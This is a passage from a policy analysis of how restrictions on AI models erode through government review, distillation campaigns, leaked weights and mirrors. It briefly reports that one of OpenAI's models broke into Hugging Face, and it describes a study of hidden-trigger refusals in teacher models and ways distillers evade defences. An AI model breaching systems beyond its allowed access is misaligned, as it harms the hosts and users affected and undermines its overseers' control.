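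The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish some encryption programs online, because foreigners could download them. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on source code, but the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the US Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

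Weights are less obviously expressive than source code, which programmers write and other programmers can read. Training software produces billions of weights, and no one can read them as an explanation of anything. But researchers publish weights to share their results and let others test them, much as they publish data. Even if weights qualify as speech, a licensing requirement might survive in court. The judges in *Junger* accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in what code can do, as well as in what it expresses. A narrow rule for models proven to be severely dangerous would therefore be easier to defend than one that covers every large model.

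The administration has so far avoided this question. The June order's statement about licensing specifically mentions the publication of models. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to some model weights, but the administration decided not to enforce it, and Reddie notes that its licence requirement did not cover open-weight models.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials presented it to selected companies the next day but did not publish it. Axios reported in September that the companies had seen a draft and suggested changes, but could not scan or photograph the final text and so had to rely on memory.

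Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites attendees who said that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. There was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) added that the framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them. It therefore does little about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have no reason to seek the US government's approval. The framework also lacks a process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

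Secrecy may put off developers that the government didn't invite. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies without a briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the review. Unlike large developers, a start-up may not know which officials to ask about what the government wants.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a separate accord with the administration: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls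 by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how companies monitor their models but don't address who may use them. The government keeps a role in the most sensitive access decisions, such as those on applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

### The dispute over licensing

The administration describes the review as voluntary and cites the order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement. It treated the export controls as a separate national security measure. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for such controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision on Anthropic and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

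Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Conner also calls the government's approach de facto licensing.

They are plainly right about Anthropic, which needed a licence from 12 to 30 June before a foreign national could use Fable, whatever the order of 2 June said about licensing. OpenAI's case is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called its cooperation voluntary, and according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown. Fear of similar treatment therefore can't explain everything OpenAI did. But the government had already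 shown that it could shut down a competitor's best models in an evening, which made its request to limit GPT-5.6 hard to refuse.

Many critics of the process still want the government to review models before release. Anthropic objected to the June order but supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress created that power and the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. According to Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill that would put oversight under civilian leadership, whereas the NSA is part of the military.

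In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments have good reason to review dual-use technology, but wants them to publish which abilities trigger a review, how long it can last, who gets early access and how a developer can appeal. The details of the tests could remain secret. US export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length and classified methods for assessing products.

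De Mooy would also let a developer go ahead when the time runs out unless the government cites a legal power to stop it. The developer could then release a dangerous model if the testers were slow. But without a deadline, officials can delay a model indefinitely without explaining why, and the June order doesn't say what happens after 30 days. The best argument for De Mooy's rule is that the government could still block a model but would have to give a reason that a court could examine.

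Access lists also need rules. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had access through government-approved lists, with no published criteria for choosing them. A security company left off the lists couldn't tell whether officials considered it a risk or had never heard of it.

### China's mandatory review

Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that developers in China must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer a generative AI service to the public. By the end of 2025, developers had completed this filing for more than 700 large models, and their products must display the filing numbers. Chinese developers know in advance that they need to file, unlike American developers, who may not know whether a model is covered until the NSA's director decides.

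Graylin and Rosenwasser use this comparison to answer the argument that regulating American developers would hand the lead to China. The Chinese industry has advanced quickly despite mandatory review, so review by itself doesn't seem to stop progress. But China's rules also control what models may say. A count of completed filings doesn't show how well the assessments detect dangerous hacking skills, how long they take or how many models fail. The requirement applies to services for the public, so it gives the authorities little control over what people abroad do with weights that a Chinese developer has published.

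## Copying a hosted model through its answers

A developer or government that restricts a hosted model controls who can send it requests, but not what people do with the answers. Someone who collects enough answers can use them to train another model to have some of the same abilities, even if the original model's weights stay private.

### How distillation works

The student's developer gathers many prompts in an area where it wants the student to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, collects the answers and discards the poor ones. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, which shifts the student's weights towards producing similar text. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to further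 train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This account comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learned to match the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that an API doesn't reveal enough for this, so outsiders have to train on the text alone. Even so, about 4 billion tokens of text can pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

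Distillation is usually only the first step. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explained that it is most useful when a model is learning a new field, such as advanced physics, and needs good examples to start from. The developer then relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to make these attempts itself, so the developer still needs a lot of computing power.

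### Which skills transfer

DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 in 2025 shows how much a student model's performance depends on its size. The students were versions of Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI compared their scores with R1's.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
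| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on the harder AIME. Some of each student's ability came from Qwen's earlier training, so the table overstates what distillation added. R1 also shows its full reasoning, which most hosted models hide.

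Mathematics and reasoning transfer well, but factual knowledge and breadth of ability transfer less reliably. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student model can keep the teacher model's headline score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable.

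Safety behaviour may not transfer either. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models to refuse whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. The teachers refused almost every time, but student models trained on their answers inherited little of this behaviour, even though they inherited skills that raised their test scores. Refusing in response to an artificial trigger isn't the same as an ordinary refusal to help with a weapon, but the result suggests that a student can learn a skill that appears throughout the answers and miss a behaviour that rarely appears in them.

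### What happens to the access limits

The student has its own weights and runs wherever its developer chooses, so the teacher's tiers, monitoring and country rules don't apply to it. Anthropic can ban an account that collected Claude's answers, but it can't control who later uses a model trained on those answers. If the student's developer publishes the weights, its users may include people Anthropic would have refused.

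Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Classifiers are not copied, because they stay on the original developer's servers. However, the copy's developer can add its own safeguards.

Access limits still reduce what others can copy. If a classifier blocks a request for an exploit, the exploit doesn't end up in anyone's training data. A developer can also reserve its strongest model for a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the public model's answers about ordinary programming can still be copied, and skill at programming is closely related to skill at hacking. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic said that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner, according to The Standard.

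Kimi K3 shows how difficult it is to establish how much of one model's ability comes from another. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026. Scientific American reported that K3 generally performed better than Claude Opus 4.8 and worse than Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

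Lambert thought Fable had probably made no difference to K3 because of the timing. The June shutdown meant that Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 came out. Collecting answers can start quickly. MiniMax, another Chinese company, redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But training and testing a model of K3's size on those answers would take longer, so Lambert's doubt is reasonable. K3 could still have benefited from the older Claude models that US officials say Moonshot also copied.

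### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic published its findings on three Chinese companies in February 2026. In its June letter, it accused a fourth, Alibaba, of running a distillation campaign against Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* called it the biggest so far.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
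|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning in long tasks |

The first three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. The operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 between 22 April and 5 June.

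Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. If each of Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Lambert also warned that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, so developers have to experiment to find which answers help.

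Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check the account records behind this claim, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But Google has also described an attack of this kind, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

### The US advisory and the replies

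The US government first made a similar accusation in April, when Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

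The agencies accused DeepSeek of copying from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and Moonshot of copying from 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of $5.6 million for a model that surprised investors. The agencies objected that this figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

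Of the companies named, Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, may matter most for access limits. The agencies said it had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning. Weeks later Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which may have shortened Project Glasswing's lead time. The accusation concerns reasoning in general, so it doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 learned to hack from American models.

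China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in July, calling them a double standard without evidence or legal basis and saying that many American companies also distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026).

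Officials from the two countries had also discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic also calls it legitimate and widely used, but that doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

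The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies called it the core of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence fits the second view better. The agencies inferred the importance of distillation partly from the scale of the campaigns, but the number of requests measures how much a company collected, not how much its model improved. Epoch AI estimated, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to the leading models' broad abilities with several times less computing power. It doubted that this could make up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage in computing power that many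 Chinese developers face. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, goes further and argues that losing access to American models wouldn't massively hamper Chinese developers. Still, needing several times less computing power would matter for access limits, because an unrestricted model could catch up sooner.

### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Some accounts were probably much busier, but a programmer could easily send 26 requests in a morning. A limit low enough to stop the whole campaign would therefore be too low for many paying customers to do their normal work.

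Developers can also ask new customers for more proof of who they are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. These users may have few official records and little time for paperwork, so some will wait longer or give up. The checks also don't stop an approved customer from reselling access.

Many developers hide the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, or show only a summary. Jiang (2026) tested this in *DistillGuard* by training a small Qwen model on a larger model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The small model scored 67.8% on a mathematics test when the answers included the reasoning and 31.4% when they didn't. Its programming score didn't fall without the reasoning, but it could already program before the experiment, so this result doesn't show how much programming skill it got from the larger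 model. Hiding the reasoning also keeps honest users from seeing where an answer went wrong. Researchers lose material too, since some prominent early work on reasoning relied on text that Google's Gemini later stopped showing.

Rewording answers barely hindered copying in Jiang's tests, and deliberate mistakes hindered it only slightly more. When Jiang replaced 30% of the teacher's answers with wrong ones, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its mathematics and programming scores barely changed. A developer that did this to everyone would give honest customers wrong answers 30% of the time. The US agencies suggest changing the answers given to both suspected and confirmed campaigns. For suspected campaigns, the options include shallower reasoning and an inconsistent style. Once a developer has confirmed that an operation is malicious, it can alter answers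 without telling the operator. If an altered answer is wrong, a misidentified customer might rely on it with no reason to doubt it.

Rerouting does less harm when a customer is wrongly flagged. Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 still gives that customer an answer and a notice of the switch. The agencies suggest sending suspected operators to a weaker model without notice, which reveals less to the operator but leaves an honest customer unable to understand or challenge the change. Rerouting also doesn't stop copying entirely. The agencies accused Z.AI of distilling Opus 4.8 itself, and Lambert noted that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one.

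Contract terms are the easiest measure to adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. According to Lambert, American academics and developers of open models used to worry a great deal about such terms, although no company had acted against the smaller groups. The terms therefore probably had more influence on people who wanted to obey them than on anyone prepared to open accounts under false names.

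### The legal position

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. A company that breaks a provider's terms may be liable for breach of contract, but an American provider could struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in China. Current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

The US government could punish the companies in other ways. After the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when distillation becomes theft of intellectual property, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The Entity List restricts American exports to the organisations on it. Members of Congress were also considering penalties. It remains difficult to distinguish ordinary use from theft. Chinese developers have asked their own regulator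 for guidance on a similar question, and American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies illegally trained models on their work.

Just Security argues for government action on grounds of national security rather than the companies' losses, because copied abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services. This is a better reason for the government to intervene, but a sanction can only deter future copying. It can't remove a skill from an already trained model, and it is even less effective once the weights are public.

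### Do the countermeasures work?

Jiang tested nine versions of the defences on three kinds of task. Only hiding the model's reasoning had a large effect, and only on mathematics. The imitator in these tests did not try to get around the defences, so one that did would probably do better.

Some newer defences look more promising in the laboratory. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the visible reasoning lowered the scores of small students that were already fairly capable. Other defences change the probability of each answer as the teacher writes it. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, derived the teacher's best response under a limit on how far its answers may change:

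new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv)

Here v is how much an answer would help a student model learn, and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose a teacher model is equally likely to give a detailed explanation with v = 1 or a brief answer with v = 0. With λ = 1, the defence lowers the probability of the explanation from 50% to about 27%. This can also hurt honest users, because the explanation that teaches a model the most may also be the one a person finds clearest.

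Allouah and colleagues then tested leading defences against students that adapted to them. These students' accuracy was roughly 50% higher than the usual tests had suggested. Students also learned something from the summaries that commercial models show in place of their full reasoning. The researchers concluded that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop". *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence that works against one kind of imitator can fail against another, so a test that doesn't specify the imitator can make the defence look better than it is.

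There is much less evidence from real services. Anthropic listed its defences in February without measuring how much they reduced copying. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and produced more exchanges in 45 days than the other three campaigns combined. The defences didn't prevent large-scale collection, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. A more useful study would compare student models trained on protected and unprotected answers from the same leading model, and count how many honest customers each defence affected.

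## Redistribution and mirrors of downloadable weights

Downloading a model's weights gives the user an exact copy of the model, whereas distillation gives a student model only some of its teacher's abilities. People who have the weights can pass them on, and some keep a mirror, a copy stored somewhere the publisher doesn't control. The publisher can still influence who gets the files first and what the best-known websites carry, but it has much less influence over people who get a copy later.

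### What a publisher can still control

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or approval before download | The publisher, through the host's software | People who download from the publisher's own page |
| Licence terms | The publisher in court, or a host under its own rules | People who accepted the licence, and perhaps people who got a copy from them |
| Excluded regions or uses | The publisher through the licence, or public authorities if the use is illegal | People the publisher can identify and sue, or anyone who breaks the law |
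| Requests to remove copies | The host | Accounts on that host |

Hugging Face lets publishers require users to register or wait for approval before downloading a model. But according to *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025), direct copies and fine-tuned versions don't have to keep that requirement, so a single approved user can make it easy for others to avoid.

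*Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a gate on its download page to record each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, not to keep people out. Its weights are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets recipients alter and share them. Users who accept the policy can therefore give copies to people who never saw it.

Other licences require users to pass the restrictions on. BigCode, a research collaboration that built a model for programming, requires anyone who shares the model or a modified version to include the same or similar use restrictions, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). Suppose Ana accepts the licence and gives Ben a copy. If she includes the terms and Ben accepts them, both are bound. If she leaves them out, Ben hasn't agreed to anything, and BigCode may have a claim only against Ana.

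A publisher's legal claim against someone who redistributes its weights could be weak. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights, which may be purely functional. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. Without copyright, the publisher has to rely on contract law, which binds only the parties to the contract. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect.

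By late 2024 no developer had tried to enforce such terms through fines or court orders, although some had suspended accounts. Henderson and Lemley point to image models whose licences forbid making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people broke this rule, but the developers did not sue them. San Francisco's city attorney, however, sued the owners of websites that misused open models. Public authorities enforcing a law against the harmful use itself don't need to show that a defendant accepted a licence, so they can also act against people who got their copy from a mirror.

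Use restrictions can also conflict with the rest of a licence. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 17.8% of the models it covers have custom licences with use policies, and another 3.4% are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. If a publisher adds such a policy to a standard open-source licence, the licence often overrides it. Terms can also differ within one family of models. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Alibaba released three sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but limited a smaller one to non-commercial use.

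A licence can also exclude whole regions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the versions that process images. A host could block downloads from European internet addresses, but it couldn't stop someone elsewhere from sending the files to people in the EU.

Hosts can act faster than courts. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, and that its staff cited the licence of a component used to build the model. The component's publisher didn't have to sue. However, the removal applied only to Hugging Face, which decided how to interpret the licence.

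### The LLaMA leak

When Meta released its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023, it tried to limit downloads to approved researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. The largest model had 65 billion weights. Applicants had to agree to a non-commercial licence, and CyberScoop reported that Meta would approve them case by case.

Meta's restriction on access to LLaMA lasted a week. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta asked the websites to remove them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights, Vice reported.

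In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asserted that it owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA. The notice named one repository, but Meta's agent said that most or all of the copies linked to it infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

US copyright law gives hosts a reason to cooperate, because a host that promptly removes material after a valid notice can avoid liability for it. An uploader can object, and the host then normally restores the material unless the complainant sues. The procedure let Meta request removal without first proving in court that copyright protects weights.

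But the notice couldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded or stop people from sharing them through BitTorrent, so LLaMA remained easy to find. Its non-commercial licence may still have discouraged established companies from building products on the leaked copy, since they had more to lose in a lawsuit than an anonymous user. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for both research and commercial use.

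### Later leaks and withdrawn models

A model can also leak when only a small group has access to it. The French developer Mistral retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make a model for a few selected customers, and in January 2024 that model appeared online without Mistral's permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported.

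The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision to make the files smaller. It still matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests, according to The Decoder. The copy also contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify its model. A publisher could give each customer a slightly different watermark, which might reveal who leaked a copy and make customers more careful, but would not help get the copy back.

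Microsoft has twice failed to withdraw a model it released deliberately. In April 2024 its researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system. It removed the speech-generating code 11 days later, after finding that people had used the system in ways it hadn't intended (Microsoft, 2025). A user had copied the largest version the day before the removal, and *vibevoice-models*, a community mirror, lists that copy as the source of its weights.

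According to the mirror's description, the weights retain Microsoft's safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer, an audio watermark and a log of requests. The disclaimer and watermark could survive copying, but logging requires software beyond the weights, and whoever runs the copy chooses that software. The mirror also lists the weights under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution, so Microsoft would have had a weaker case for removing this copy than Meta had with LLaMA.

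### How many people can hold a secret copy?

As with access to Mythos Preview, the chance of a leak grows with the number of people involved. It also grows with the time they have the weights. If each holder has the same monthly chance p of leaking a copy, and the holders act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n·t)

Here n is the number of holders and t is the number of months. The table assumes p = 0.1%, which is an illustration rather than a measured rate.

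| Holders | Expected leaks in six months | Chance of at least one in six months | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 6% | Almost 6 years |
| 50 | 0.3 | 26% | 14 months |
| 200 | 1.2 | 70% | 3.5 months |
| 1,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 3 weeks |

To keep the risk of a leak within six months below 10%, the publisher could approve no more than 17 holders. Better security helps, but not enough to make a large group safe. Even if each of the 1,000 holders were a tenth as likely to leak the weights, the chance of a leak in that time would be about 45%.

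In practice, some holders are more careful than others, and their risks aren't independent. A flaw in software they all use could expose many copies at once. The calculation also treats an organisation as one holder, although dozens of its employees may be able to copy the files.

A gate with approval is therefore most useful for a small group and a short period. With fifty holders, the chance of a leak during a two-week preview would be only about 2%. A publisher that approves a thousand researchers should expect the weights to become public, so it should approve that many only if it could accept a public release. If not, it can instead let the researchers study the weights in an environment that blocks copying, as the RUSI report on outside evaluators recommends.

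Registration without approval shouldn't count as a safeguard against misuse, but it can still be worthwhile. It gives the publisher a rough count of interested people and a way to contact them about a serious flaw.

### Theft as involuntary release

Stolen weights can spread the same way leaked ones do, even if the developer never planned to release them. A thief may instead keep them secret. For example, a government that stole a model for its own intelligence service would have little reason to publish it. Fewer people can then misuse the model, but the developer may not know that anyone else has it.

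The size of the weight files gives a developer some protection against theft. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the model would take more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. This protection is weaker when a thief can compress the weights first or when many customers have their own copies.

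Hosts also need protection, because they may store weights that publishers have gated. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covers a break-in at Hugging Face, the biggest host, by one of OpenAI's models. The breach is evidence that Hugging Face is vulnerable, but not that anyone took gated weights.

### How copies and modified versions spread

Most copying is legal and useful. People compress models to run on cheaper machines or fine-tune them for new tasks. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face came from others. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 came directly from it, so a publisher that tracked only direct copies would have missed most of the descendants.

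Many users get a model from an intermediary. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. A community account that repackages other developers' models had 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. An archive copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among the ten most downloaded models.

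Deleting the page of a model whose safeguards have been removed achieves little, because copies stay online, often under other accounts and sometimes on other websites. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

In the same study, three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies, so a host could remove about half of them by closing those accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Other people could upload the files again, but that takes effort. 10a Labs also found that the number of applications using these models grew when the models became easier to install, rather than when more models appeared. Making copies harder to find can therefore reduce casual misuse.

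### Do licence terms travel with the weights?

Weights often lose their original licence terms as they are redistributed. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation of derivative models to the next, sometimes contrary to those terms.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) checked about 362,000 links between models and the applications that use them, and found a licence conflict in 35.5%. In most of these cases, the model had a licence written for AI, often with limits on use, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications using models with AI licences kept the same type of licence.

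These figures probably overstate the number of actual breaches. An application may contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, in which case its developer hasn't redistributed the weights and may not need to copy the licence. The result also depends on how researchers interpret the terms. A European Commission tool that lacks rules for AI licences found conflicts in 3.2% of the links.

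Many developers ignore even simple licence conditions. Permissive licences usually require anyone who redistributes a model to keep the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. When a model did have the required text and notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. If so few developers copy a short notice, a publisher can't expect its ban on a harmful use to reach everyone who uses the model.

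### How a mirror becomes a service

A company that downloads a model's weights can host the model on its own servers and charge for requests through an API. The company decides who may open an account, what they may ask and how long to keep records. The original developer's rules apply only if the licence or a separate contract requires them. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats this freedom over hosting as one of the main things that open release gives other companies.

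Hosting services make the cost of hardware less of a barrier to using open-weight models. A user who cannot afford the processors to run a large model can pay a host a small amount per request. This helps universities and public bodies, which often lack the equipment to use an open model, as Stinckwich and colleagues observe. It also helps attackers with small budgets. 10a Labs found a commercial host that sells access to models without the usual safeguards.

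Hosting can also restore some control. A third-party host has accounts, payments and servers, so it can monitor customers or remove a model in response to a court order. It is easier for a government to regulate a few large hosts than everyone with a copy on a laptop. But users can move to a host with looser rules, so one careful company can protect only its own service.

Hugging Face has great influence over which models people find. In September 2026, when the platform held more than three million models, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that it would stay open to every model builder. Nvidia sells the processors that run these models, so it has a commercial reason to keep them widely available. Other services aim to make models impossible to remove. Pirate Face, for example, advertises peer-to-peer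 copies that no single owner controls.

Unofficial copies can also harm the people who download them. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (May 2026) described a page that imitated an OpenAI open-weight model and installed data-stealing software. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though its creators may have inflated the number, before Hugging Face disabled it. A publisher that withdraws a popular model may push honest users towards strangers' copies. The publisher can reduce this danger by publishing hashes of the official files, which let users check that a copy is unchanged.

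### Substitution by open-weight models

People who lose access to a hosted model can do without a copy of it if another model can do the job. On 13 June 2026, the day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under the US government's order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. A customer who had just lost Fable 5 could use GLM-5.2 without an account or a nationality check.

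Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected when and how the company released it, but not whether it existed. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This probably overstates their share of the whole market. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's figures because the service has a limited range of users and favours models that lack an API elsewhere.

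How much a substitute undermines a restriction depends on the task. GLM-5.2 could replace Fable for much ordinary programming, so the order probably harmed many customers less than it would have a year earlier. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 still trailed the best hosted models by months, so it didn't give an attacker everything that Mythos could. The order may have kept the most dangerous abilities scarce while moving some honest users to a model that nobody monitors.

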